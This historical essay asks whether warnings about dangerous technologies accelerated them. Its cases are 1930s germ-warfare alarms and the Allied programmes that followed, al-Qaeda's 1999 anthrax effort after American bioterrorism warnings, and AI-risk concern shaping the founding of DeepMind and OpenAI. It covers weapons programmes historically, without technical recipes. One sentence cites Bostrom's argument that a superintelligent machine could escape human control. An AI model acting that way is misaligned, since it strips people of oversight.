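Hugh-Jones's letters show how weak the evidence for the student theory was. In one from the Meselson Archive (1990), he mentions a story that two German students dropped bacterial cultures onto the Metro tracks. The story came from the French physiologist André Mayer, but Mayer's son could not remember it when Hugh-Jones asked him. The following year Hugh-Jones (1991) wrote that the anecdote was a simple and logical way to make sense of the experiments. He had left open the possibility of forgery, "though I doubt it". He had sometimes wondered whether the Germans had forged everything themselves, but thought their response had been too inept for that.

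Nordmann takes that last idea more seriously. He suggests that Germany, still weak in 1934, might have wanted its neighbours to think it had a terrible weapon. He has no direct evidence for this, and Germany promptly denied the story, which would be odd if it wanted people to believe it. Steed's executrix believed that he destroyed the documents in 1939, but the British Library's *Wickham Steed Papers* include German reports and memoranda on bacteriological weapons, so the documents or copies of them may survive.

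### Hankey's inquiry

Airminded's *Black death rain* recounts that the British War Cabinet had already discussed in February 1917 whether the enemy might drop germs from the air. Its experts called the possibility remote, and ministers decided to do nothing. In the 1920s British intelligence collected reports, mostly hearsay, of interest in germ weapons in Germany, the Soviet Union and elsewhere. These reports did not lead to a programme either.

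Steed got more of a response. He reportedly showed his papers before publication to Sir Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning. Three leading bacteriologists then examined the allegations for Hankey. They thought germ warfare unlikely but would not rule it out. In the documents' favour, they said that a country planning such an attack would run experiments much like the ones described.

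That is weak evidence that the documents were genuine, since a competent forger would also have described plausible experiments. But it gave Hankey reason to worry even if they were forged, because his own experts now agreed that someone could sensibly try this. In two further memoranda, the bacteriologists called the subject uncertain but expected even the threat of an attack to have a considerable psychological effect.

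In November 1936, more than two years after the article, the government formed a Bacteriological Warfare Subcommittee, chaired by Hankey, to report on whether germ warfare was practicable and to recommend countermeasures. The National Archives' *Bacteriological Warfare* lists records of its meetings up to 1939.

The subcommittee had little information about Germany, and Hankey dismissed a summary of it as "probably scrappy". A source "who has proved reliable in the past" had said in 1934 that a German course for gas specialists included a part on bacteria, apparently without saying whether it taught attack or defence. Another report, which the subcommittee considered "doubtful", claimed that the chemist Hugo Stoltzenberg was leading German research on anthrax. Steed had discussed Stoltzenberg's work in a second article in August 1934, and the report repeated one of Steed's claims about how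 the Germans would drop the germs, so it may have been based on his own story.

On this evidence, the British prepared for an attack but built no weapons. They began to stockpile vaccines, and in 1938 they created an Emergency Bacteriological Service to deal with wartime outbreaks. Sir Edward Mellanby, the secretary of the Medical Research Council, thought the name "too disturbing to the public mind", and the service became the Emergency Public Health Laboratory Service. It later dropped "Emergency" from its name and did ordinary public health work for decades after the war.

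### Porton Down

Weapons work began only after the war started. In October 1940, with France defeated and Britain expecting invasion, the bacteriologist Paul Fildes moved with a small group to Porton Down, the government's chemical defence station. At first the group studied how to counter a germ attack at short notice.

In December 1941 Hankey, by then a minister, wrote to Winston Churchill proposing to make anthrax-laced cattle feed that could kill German livestock. Churchill approved the plan. By 1943 Britain had stockpiled the feed and built a prototype anthrax bomb for use against people, both intended for retaliation. Nordmann reports that neither the War Cabinet nor the government's Biological Warfare Committee ever reviewed the move towards retaliation. Hankey, who called it "offence for defence", had made the move on his own initiative.

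Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, later urged him to obtain anthrax bombs from the United States, but this did not mean that Churchill wanted to use them first. In *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*, Jones and Lewis (1987) reject a 1981 television report that he had advocated using anthrax against Germany; Lewis explains that Churchill had pressed his officials to consider poison gas.

The British programme was small, and a review of Brian Balmer's *Britain and Biological Warfare* describes repeated delays, shortages of money and considerable ambivalence about offensive research. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Nordmann cites, the British decided against using anthrax partly because they believed that Germany could retaliate in kind. That belief was mistaken, and it had earlier helped to justify building the weapon.

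### Banting's warnings in Canada

Canada's programme began with Sir Frederick Banting, who won a Nobel Prize for his part in discovering insulin. In 1937 he sent a seven-page letter to General Andrew McNaughton of the National Research Council, arguing that aircraft had greatly increased the danger of chemical and germ attacks. Library and Archives Canada (2009) describes him as anxious to contribute with another war approaching.

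The government's first response was defensive. In October 1938 it told the health department to form a subcommittee on protection against germ warfare, and the agriculture department to protect livestock. The army was unconvinced. Colonel Wally Goforth of the General Staff said military men found germ weapons unpredictable and "unsoldierly".

By June 1940 Banting was convinced that germ weapons had contributed to Germany's victories in France and the Netherlands. Nordmann could not find what had led him to this conclusion, and Germany had won with conventional forces. Banting also attacked the scientists who had advised the British government, warning that civilian and military lives might depend on their advice. He believed the only safe defence against a weapon came from "a complete preparation for the offensive use of that weapon".

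Banting found the money outside the government. A deputy defence minister who had worked in industry introduced him to the heads of a department-store chain, a railway and a distillery, among others. Private donors gave about $1.3 million in eighteen months, which funded research on radar, submarine detection and uranium as well as germ warfare. In November 1940 Banting got permission to set up a pilot plant, and a secret committee of scientists formed around the work.

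Banting died in a plane crash in February 1941 on his way to Britain, where he reportedly planned to ask for faster work on germ weapons. The Canadian work dwindled after his death but revived as the British and Americans took more interest. By November 1942 Canada was paying for a project to supply Britain with anthrax. The project closed in August 1943, after several of its staff went to hospital with an unexplained fever.

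### The American programme

American officers and scientists had heard the warnings for years without acting on them. In 1933 Major Leon Fox, a medical officer in the Chemical Warfare Service, argued that germs were so difficult to make and store that such weapons were more theoretical than practical. The army's war planners asked for advice on germ warfare on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, according to a chronology quoted by the University of Oxford. In 1940 government scientists met to consider a possible attack on the United States, and most thought germ warfare was not a significant threat.

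George Merck, the head of a pharmaceutical company, ran much of the wartime programme and wrote two accounts of its origins. In an internal history from November 1944, quoted by the University of Oxford, he called Steed's article "highly sensational" but added that people believed the documents might be genuine. He was more doubtful by the end of the war. *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, his secret report to the Secretary of War, says that the documents' authenticity "was never proven", though the article had stimulated speculation.

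Merck puts more weight on German agents' infection of animals in the United States during the First World War and on later intelligence reports about foreign programmes. By 1941 there were enough of these reports to worry officials, although he concedes that they rested largely on rumour. That October the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to study the danger. The committee reported in February 1942 that germ warfare was feasible and advised the government to assume that a nation at war would vigorously use any method that seemed to offer an advantage.

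This advice made evidence about Germany almost unnecessary. The committee assumed that an enemy would use any weapon that could work, so its own finding that germ warfare was feasible was reason enough to prepare.

On 29 April Stimson wrote to President Roosevelt that germ warfare was "dirty business" but that the country had to be ready. He suggested giving the work to a civilian agency, partly so that the public would not suspect the War Department of planning to use germs offensively. He added that the work would necessarily produce knowledge of offensive methods, and he did not rule out reprisals. Roosevelt approved in May, and Merck became director of the new War Research Service. Its orders covered defence and the means to retaliate.

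Construction at Camp Detrick, the main research site in Maryland, began in April 1943. That December the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, reported that Germany might be planning to use germ weapons, perhaps in missiles aimed at Britain. Merck calls the intelligence "meager and inconclusive", but a military subcommittee he chaired took it seriously because American, British and Canadian research had shown that such an attack was feasible.

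The army took over the whole programme in 1944. According to Nordmann, the programme had 4,036 people at its peak, and authorised spending on its four main sites was about $46 million, a small fraction of the cost of the atomic bomb. One site, in Indiana, was meant to produce germ weapons, but its staff were still testing the plant for safety when the war ended. Stimson had forbidden anyone to stockpile lethal material without his consent.

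### What Germany had

In May 1942 Hitler ordered that German research on germ warfare be strictly defensive, and he repeated the order in March 1943. Germany never tried to match the Allied programmes. Scientific American's *The Nazis' Biowarfare Program at Dachau* calls Hitler's reasons unclear. Writers have suggested that he disliked germ weapons because he had been gassed in the First World War or had a phobia about microbes.

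Some Germans were nevertheless interested in using germ weapons offensively. At Dachau, an SS institute for the study of insects examined whether mosquitoes could be used as a weapon to spread malaria. One recommendation by its director, Eduard May, reads like advice for someone planning to use them. Klaus Reinhardt, who found the documents, thinks the work was at an early stage and probably not very effective. Many records that might have settled the question no longer exist.

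Two witnesses described larger plans. Kurt Blome, who coordinated the research under cover of a cancer institute in occupied Poland, told American interrogators that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had directed him to develop offensive weapons without Hitler's approval. Walter Schreiber, an army doctor, testified at Nuremberg that Hitler had entrusted preparations for germ warfare to Hermann Göring in 1943. Their accounts of Hitler's role conflict. Both men also had reasons to shape their stories, since Blome was explaining his conduct to his captors and Schreiber was a prisoner of the Soviet Union. But neither described a usable weapon. Blome said that the Red Army captured his laboratory before he could begin, and Schreiber said that delays had kept the plans from taking effect.

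After visiting more than seventy sites, the American Alsos mission concluded that Germany's work on germ weapons had been defensive. Nordmann thinks this was wrong, and Julian Perry Robinson called it absurd. They have a case if "defensive" means that no German wanted a germ weapon. But the conclusion looks about right as a description of what Germany could have done to London or New York.

The historian Erhard Geissler argues that knowledge of British, French, American, Canadian and Soviet research also motivated Germany's own germ-warfare research. Some of the danger was real, as the Germans had learned when they captured French germ-warfare laboratories in 1940. But German officials also believed false reports, including claims that British aircraft had dropped crop-eating beetles on German fields. In 1944 Heinrich Kliewe, the bacteriologist who assessed this intelligence, wrote that reports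 from Britain and America were too limited to show how well prepared those countries were, and the Allies knew roughly as little about Germany.

### From defence to offence

It is hard to prepare for a germ attack without learning how to make one. A government cannot vaccinate everybody against every disease, so its scientists have to find out which germs an enemy could produce and deliver, and what those germs would do to the people exposed. An attacker would need the same information. Stimson made this point to Roosevelt, writing that no proper defence was possible "without a thorough study of means of offense".

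Britain, Canada and the United States all went from studying how a germ attack would work to developing weapons because they counted the ability to retaliate as part of defence. The Geneva Protocol left room for this. To threaten retaliation, a government needs bombs, factories and trained staff, which it could also use to attack first. In Britain the move from study to weapons development took about a year, from Fildes's arrival at Porton Down to Hankey's letter about cattle feed.

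The Allies kept their germ weapons secret, which seriously weakened the argument for retaliation. A weapon can deter only an enemy that knows or suspects its opponent has it, an objection Bernstein makes to the British programme. The weapons might still have been useful after a German attack, but they could do little to prevent one. Because of the secrecy, German intelligence would also have had no way to tell, if it did learn of the work, whether the Allies meant to strike first.

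Some defences did not need weapons research on this scale. The British emergency laboratories could identify an outbreak whether an attack or a contaminated well had caused it. They could not have shown the government which attacks were feasible, so they would not have satisfied Banting or Stimson. But they addressed much of the danger Steed had described, and they were useful even though no attack came.

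### Steed, the spies and the war

Steed's article probably started the British inquiry. Hankey read it before he asked for advice, and his experts addressed the danger it described. Earlier intelligence reports had prompted no comparable response. Nordmann attributes the British programme directly to Steed, which is fair for the expert memoranda of 1934 but much less so for what came later.

By the time the subcommittee met in November 1936, Hitler had openly rebuilt the German air force and sent troops into the Rhineland. British officials were planning for air raids of every kind and would probably have considered germ attacks before long. In France, two authors cited Steed's documents, saying they could not vouch for them but had no right to doubt them. But when France revived its research in 1935, it had an older programme to return to and a more immediate reason to fear Germany.

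Steed may have brought the British medical preparations forward by a year or two. The case for crediting him with the anthrax bomb is much weaker, because the bomb came nearly a decade after his article and followed the outbreak of war and the fall of France. Without the article, Fildes might have arrived at Porton Down less prepared, but a government that expected invasion would still have had reason to send him there.

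Steed's article did not motivate the American programme. It was six years old when government scientists decided that germ warfare was no great menace, and Merck mentions it only as a source of speculation. Officials changed course in 1941, when the country was close to war and intelligence reports had accumulated. The intelligence was poor, but it came through official channels when officials were already looking for threats, and it probably brought the first studies forward by some months. After Pearl Harbor, the committee's assumption that an enemy would use any promising weapon would have justified much of the programme even without the intelligence.

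Banting's warnings are the best evidence in this story that one person's alarm accelerated a programme. Nordmann wondered whether John Buchan, the novelist who became Governor General of Canada, might have passed Steed's idea to Banting, since Buchan and Steed had worked in the same wartime propaganda office, but he found no written evidence. Banting seems to have reached his conclusions himself, and he led the work that he had called for. He raised money that the army would not have spent, and the work slowed when he died. It recovered because Britain wanted anthrax and the United States wanted a partner with room for tests, so Banting may have brought the Canadian programme forward without making it much larger in the end.

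## Western alarm about bioterrorism and al-Qaeda's interest in it

Al-Qaeda's attempt to make germ weapons is the best-known example of a warning interesting someone who wants to do harm, a more direct danger than the fear of a rival that drove most of the Allied work. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, told a colleague in a private message that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept worrying about them. He wrote this a month before the programme began, when he had no public to impress and no outcome to explain, so it is a better kind of evidence than Szilard's recollections or the hearsay about Ishii. Some writers, however, have used it to support much larger claims than Zawahiri made.

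### A computer bought in Kabul

The message came to light by chance. Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*, was in Kabul in the autumn of 2001 and needed a new computer. ArtsJournal (2004), quoting his later *Atlantic* article, reports that he paid $1,100 for a desktop and a laptop that had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November, the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997. American officials confirmed that the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*.

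Many of the files concern routine office matters that a forger would be unlikely to invent. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) reports that members called al-Qaeda "the company". History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes Zawahiri demanding to know why a subordinate had run up a mobile-phone bill of $756 after reporting communication expenses of $300.

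Zawahiri addressed the April message to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it at length in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the West Point military academy. Zawahiri had read most of a book about the weapons and was passing on what he had learned. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about them since before the First World War, and that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He added that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention", which it had done by saying again and again that such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get.

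He did not name the book in the part that Pita and Gunaratna quote. Milton Leitenberg, an American specialist on biological weapons, guesses that it was a 1970s volume by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Zawahiri also asked Atef to find him further reading, including mid-century journal articles and three books, dated 1921, 1949 and 1964. One of the books, *Peace or Pestilence*, was a warning from an earlier generation, judging by its title.

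This literature was public and decades older than the statements that had caught Zawahiri's attention. Anyone with access to a good library could have learned about germ weapons at any time in the previous fifty years, but Zawahiri says al-Qaeda had not thought to look. In Bostrom's terms, the statements had created an attention hazard.

### The warnings of the 1990s

American officials had reason to worry about germ weapons. Between 1989 and 1992 the West learned that the Soviet Union had built an enormous secret germ weapons programme after ratifying a treaty that banned it. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had made and stockpiled such weapons. That March the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, and investigators discovered that it had also spent years trying to produce germ weapons.

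US Secretary of Defense William Cohen gave the best-remembered warning. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on a Sunday television programme and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. In the PBS Frontline interview *William S. Cohen*, he called germ warfare "not only the threat of tomorrow" but the threat of today, and predicted that more countries would develop such weapons as information spread on the internet.

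*Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) collects similar statements by other people with official standing. In 1997 a Pentagon advisory board described chemical and germ weapons as relatively easy to obtain, without large or expensive facilities. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote that biological weapons were potent and cheap and that the technology was readily available. Two prominent public health experts, D. A. Henderson and Michael Osterholm, popularised the saying that an attack was not a matter of whether, just when.

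Leitenberg thinks these statements greatly exaggerated how easily a terrorist group could make a germ weapon and how many people it would kill. Even a state with money and trained staff could fail, as Iraq did more than once in the 1970s. Some experts pointed out the difficulty at the time. Steven Block, who chaired a Pentagon study of biological weapons in the late 1990s, explained that producing a suitable agent was not as trivial as people sometimes claimed.

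### The Yogurt project

Atef and Zawahiri started their chemical and biological weapons programme in May 1999. They called it *al-Zabadi*, Arabic for yogurt, and gave it $2,000 to $4,000. The Combating Terrorism Center's profile *Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid ‘Umar* (2011) names the Egyptian bomb-maker known as Abu Khabab as the programme's head. He is best known for chemical experiments on dogs, which al-Qaeda videotaped. After some months Zawahiri concluded that the early work, which seems to have been on a chemical weapon, had been "wasted effort and money".

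Zawahiri had told Atef that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. He found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council, who travelled to Europe in 1999 to look for anthrax cultures, vaccines and equipment. In his letters to Zawahiri, Rauf wrote a good deal about money and asked for his air fare. He reported that he had not been able to get a strain that causes disease, and according to Leitenberg he was not prepared to do any of the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

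Yazid Sufaat then took over. He was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps, with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university, and belonged to Jemaah Islamiyah, a South-East Asian group allied with al-Qaeda. He spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory in Kandahar. The American invasion that October ended the work there, and the Malaysian police arrested him in December.

Writers disagree about how far the programme got. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, says that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. Sufaat told al-Qaeda's leaders that his work had succeeded, but he was reporting to the people who paid for it. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been extensive and well organised. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated a biological agent, which it did not name,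 but said that questions remained about whether those reports were reliable.

Leitenberg, who obtained some of the captured papers through a declassification request, found no sign in them of a dangerous bacterial culture. He thinks the group could have obtained only a harmless strain used to vaccinate animals. If so, Harmouch could be right that al-Qaeda had anthrax strains, even if it was not close to having a weapon. By February 2002 American forces had examined more than 110 sites in Afghanistan. Their commander, General Tommy Franks, said they had found evidence that al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons but none that it had made one.

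### Leitenberg's charge

Leitenberg blames the people who gave the warnings for encouraging terrorists' interest in biological weapons. In 2005 he wrote that inflated predictions "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences". He went further in a 2009 chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, writing that an overheated American discussion had "provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts. He added that if terrorists ever succeed with a germ weapon, much of the blame will belong to those who kept telling them how useful one would be. He quotes Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, who said "We invented nuclear terror" in making the same complaint about nuclear weapons.

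Leitenberg argues more broadly that bioterrorism was a small danger compared with ordinary disease. When Tara O'Toole, who ran a biosecurity centre in Pittsburgh, called it one of the most pressing problems on the planet, he replied, "No. Absolutely not." The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) quotes the reply with approval. By then the rhetoric had grown. According to *Bioweapons*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of an earlier book by Leitenberg, Bill Frist, the leader of the Senate, wanted a biodefence research effort that would dwarf the Manhattan Project. These later statements cannot have caused a programme that began in 1999, but Leitenberg fears that they will encourage another.

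The two halves of his argument conflict. If terrorists are as incompetent as he says, attracting their interest does little harm, and if attracting it is dangerous, the officials were right to take the threat seriously. He can answer that a group with no skill today may recruit skilled people later, and that years of publicity give it a reason to keep trying. The officials' position is harder to defend, because anyone who believed that a few people with simple materials could kill half of Washington should have hesitated to announce it on television.

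### Other things that could have drawn al-Qaeda's attention

Zawahiri wrote of "the enemy" and did not say whom he had heard. Leitenberg says Zawahiri meant Cohen and the bag of sugar, but he cites a personal communication, not a file from the computer. Pita and Gunaratna also mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan, which they trace to another of Leitenberg's books. They say only that Zawahiri was "possibly" referring to Cohen. Since Zawahiri complained of repeated statements, he may well have been thinking of American anxiety in general rather than a single speaker.

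The dates fit the Cohen story poorly too. Leitenberg writes in his 2009 chapter that al-Qaeda's effort to obtain anthrax ran from 1997 to 2001. Cohen appeared on television on 16 November 1997, so if the effort began that year, he could have inspired it only if it started in the last six weeks. According to the computer files, the programme began in May 1999, which leaves plenty of time. But in April Zawahiri was already reminding Atef that they had "previously discussed" the need for a specialist, so the two men had been considering the project for a while.

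Al-Qaeda had shown interest in other unconventional weapons well before this. According to Harmouch, it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, at least 375 times the starting budget of the Yogurt project. Salama and Hansell reviewed the claims about al-Qaeda and such weapons in *Does Intent Equal Capability?* (2005) and judged most of them uncorroborated. But Pita and Gunaratna describe a committee for weapons of mass destruction within the structure that al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, members "escalated" their chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, which implies that they had already begun.

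How well this fits with Zawahiri's remark depends on what he meant by "them". Leitenberg inserts "biological weapons" in brackets when he quotes the sentence. Zawahiri does mention germ attacks in the message, but one of the books he wanted was about chemical warfare, and the programme that followed covered both. He could have been telling the truth if he meant only germ weapons, but if he meant chemical weapons as well, it is hard to believe that al-Qaeda's leaders needed American officials to point them out four years after the attack in Tokyo.

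George Tenet, the director of the CIA at the time, said that attack first interested al-Qaeda in weapons of mass destruction. His explanation is compatible with Zawahiri's, since a general interest that began with Aum Shinrikyo could have turned to biological weapons after the American warnings. The attack had also helped to alarm the Americans. Some of the warnings' apparent influence may therefore have come from Aum Shinrikyo's attack, which al-Qaeda could have read about without Cohen's warnings.

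Al-Qaeda's leaders gave other reasons for wanting such weapons. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty, and told a Pakistani journalist in 2001 that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. He was almost certainly bluffing. Other jihadists argued that using such weapons would be fair retaliation, because they regarded American missiles and bombs as weapons of mass destruction too.

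### Awareness, intent and capability

A group is aware of a weapon when its leaders know that it exists and see it as something they might use. It has intent when they decide to pursue the weapon, and capability when they can make and use it. Zawahiri's message is strong evidence that American warnings contributed to al-Qaeda's awareness, because he said so privately, at the time, to someone who could have contradicted him.

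The message is weaker evidence that the warnings changed al-Qaeda's intent. It clearly shows that Zawahiri wanted the weapons, and he repeated the warnings' claim that they were simple to make, which was a reason to choose them over others. But his organisation already wanted to kill large numbers of Americans. It had bombed two American embassies in Africa eight months earlier, and bin Laden had made his declaration about religious duty. The warnings may have led al-Qaeda to consider biological weapons without making it more intent on killing.

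The warnings added almost nothing to al-Qaeda's capability. Cohen did not explain how to make anything, and he and others overstated how easy it was. Zawahiri's budget of a few thousand dollars suggests that he partly believed them. He could have spent the money and the specialists' time on something that worked. It would still be reckless to count this as a benefit of exaggeration, because terrorists may become more competent, and Sufaat's laboratory might have achieved more if he had kept it for several years.

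Al-Qaeda would probably have turned to germ weapons even without the American alarm, through Aum Shinrikyo or its own search for ways to cause mass casualties. But it might have done so later, and a delay of two and a half years would have prevented the programme altogether, because al-Qaeda lost its Afghan bases at the end of 2001. The warnings may well have accelerated the programme, and without them there might have been none. The programme was small. It had hardly any money, employed one scientist who would not do the laboratory work and another who ran out of time, and left no known victims.

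### What the alarm paid for

Cohen was trying to prepare the country for an attack, and to some extent he did. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997), seven months before he held up the sugar, he described a programme to help some 120 cities train for chemical and biological terrorism. Mayors and members of Congress are unlikely to fund protection against a threat they have never heard of. Harmouch credits American vigilance since 2001 with preventing an al-Qaeda attack with such weapons, and that vigilance needs political support.

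Most of the money came later, though, in response to anthrax that someone posted to several addresses in the United States in the autumn of 2001. It made 22 people ill and killed five of them. By 2009 the government had appropriated $64 billion for defence against biological weapons. The earlier warning had been about foreign terrorists with simple materials, but in August 2008 the FBI named the culprit as Bruce Ivins, an American scientist who had worked for 27 years at the army's own institute for research on defence against germs.

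The director of the World Trade Center recalled that security experts had told him to expect chemical or biological terrorism, "the coming wave", and that he had bought protective suits and training for his guards. Al-Qaeda instead attacked the center with airliners. The day after the attack, Cohen, who had left office by then, predicted that al-Qaeda's next one would be biological.

Leitenberg also objects that biodefence displaced other spending. Under the 2006 budget, the National Institutes of Health were to spend $1.76 billion on biodefence research and $120 million on influenza, which killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year. Despite the government's warnings about bioterrorism, the Pentagon sold surplus laboratory equipment and 286,000 protective suits between 1999 and 2003 for about a tenth of their original cost, and some of the equipment ended up with buyers abroad. The sales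 began while Cohen was still Secretary of Defense.

Cities could have prepared the defences that proved useful, such as training for hospitals and fire crews, even if no one had told the public that germ weapons were easy to make. Block's view that an attack was possible but took expertise few groups had was reason enough for the training. Cohen might have found it harder to get the money that way. But Zawahiri remembered the part of the American discussion that Cohen and the others had exaggerated, the claim that the weapons were simple to produce.

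## Concern about AI risk and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Early warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, mostly reached sympathetic programmers and investors, unlike the American warnings about germ weapons, which reached an enemy who wanted to do harm. Some of these programmers and investors then founded or financed the companies that led the race to build AGI. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres finds it plausible that there would be no such race today without the people who say AGI could kill everyone. Emails and testimony from the founders support part of this claim, most clearly for OpenAI, but they are much less useful for estimating how much later AI would otherwise have arrived.

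### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, talked about the dangers of AGI before he helped found a company to build it. He contributed to a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had started in 2001. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied how to keep a superhuman machine friendly to people. The institute's Canadian branch awarded Legg a $10,000 prize. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk that Legg gave to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009. Legg's last slide described what might happen in the early 2020s, which he called the Halloween Scenario.

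Legg founded DeepMind in London the next year with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In *Sebastian Mallaby*, an interview with the author of a book about Hassabis, Topol says the company's mission in 2010 was to achieve superintelligence by 2030. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had created, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ a close second. He said the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

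The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg thought this was a chicken-and-egg problem because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so abstract work on its safety would be shaky. That is a reason to study possible designs, but not to build one as fast as possible. He also worried about what warnings might do. He said too few people were aware of the danger, but by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

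Legg therefore knew the warnings before he founded DeepMind, and had given some himself. It is less clear whether he founded it because of the danger. He told TIME that more than two decades earlier he had first predicted human-level AI by about 2028, and someone who expects a technology that soon may simply want to be the one who builds it. He also recalled bringing up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers" and he valued people who could think about it calmly.

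The circle of people warning about AI risk helped DeepMind more clearly by helping it find money. In 2006, Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the technology investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where Legg and Hassabis both spoke in 2010. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel. Torres adds that Hassabis followed Thiel to his mansion to ask for support, and that Thiel gave DeepMind $1.85 million.

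Legg and Hassabis were speaking at a conference that Thiel had co-founded, so they could probably have met him without Yudkowsky's introduction. A meeting seems less likely without the conference. However, Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear. *Book review*, another essay on Mallaby's book, says he was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream.

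If Thiel was right that AGI had become mainstream by 2012, DeepMind's founders might have found other backers within two or three years of 2010. The reviewer calls his judgement bizarre for 2012, and Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, also remembers the period differently. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. If Altman is right, other backers would have been hard to find, and the $1.85 million invested in 2010 mattered much more than its size suggests.

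Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, invested in AI companies because he was worried about the technology. "I want to displace money that doesn't care", he told Semafor. Its article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* recounts that he was a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a restaurant in San Francisco's airport. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that superior machines would wipe people out, according to *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post by someone who heard him. Around the same time he invested in DeepMind and joined its board.

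Torres says Tallinn played a crucial role in starting the race, but Tallinn's investment in DeepMind is weak evidence for this. Tallinn has pointed out that he took no part in the first round of funding and that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company. He may have had more influence as a board member, but DeepMind already existed and had a rich backer.

Only part of Yudkowsky's influence was due to his warnings. His mailing list included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics, and the Summit covered AGI's promise as well as its danger. Legg and Hassabis could have met a wealthy enthusiast at a conference that did not discuss extinction. But without concern about AI risk, Tallinn would have had no reason to invest, and the Summit would have been a different event.

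### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining a large company, but he was short of money and disliked raising it. That summer Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and pursue goals that leave no room for them. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it in a February 2015 blog post, where he also called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

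Three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman proposed building it in a message to Musk. The message is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn mostly from a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" that the world would own through a non-profit, with staff paid what they would earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

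In June, Altman set out a mission "to create the first general AI" and use it to give power to individuals. He said safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, decide how to use the technology when the right course wasn't obvious. He had also been planning an open letter calling for regulation, but now thought it best to release it once the laboratory was under way, with a note that the work had made him think about what limits the world needed. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

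These emails are much better evidence than most of what survives about Szilard or Ishii. Altman and Musk had both recommended Bostrom's book before they wrote them, and Altman took only four sentences to argue that the danger was a reason to start a laboratory. But Altman later said he already wanted to start an AGI effort in 2014, so the danger may have given him an argument for something he hoped to do anyway.

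Musk testified in court in April 2026 that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk said this was why OpenAI exists, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* quotes him saying, "We had to have a counterpoint against Google." Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also said he had explained his fears to President Obama in 2015.

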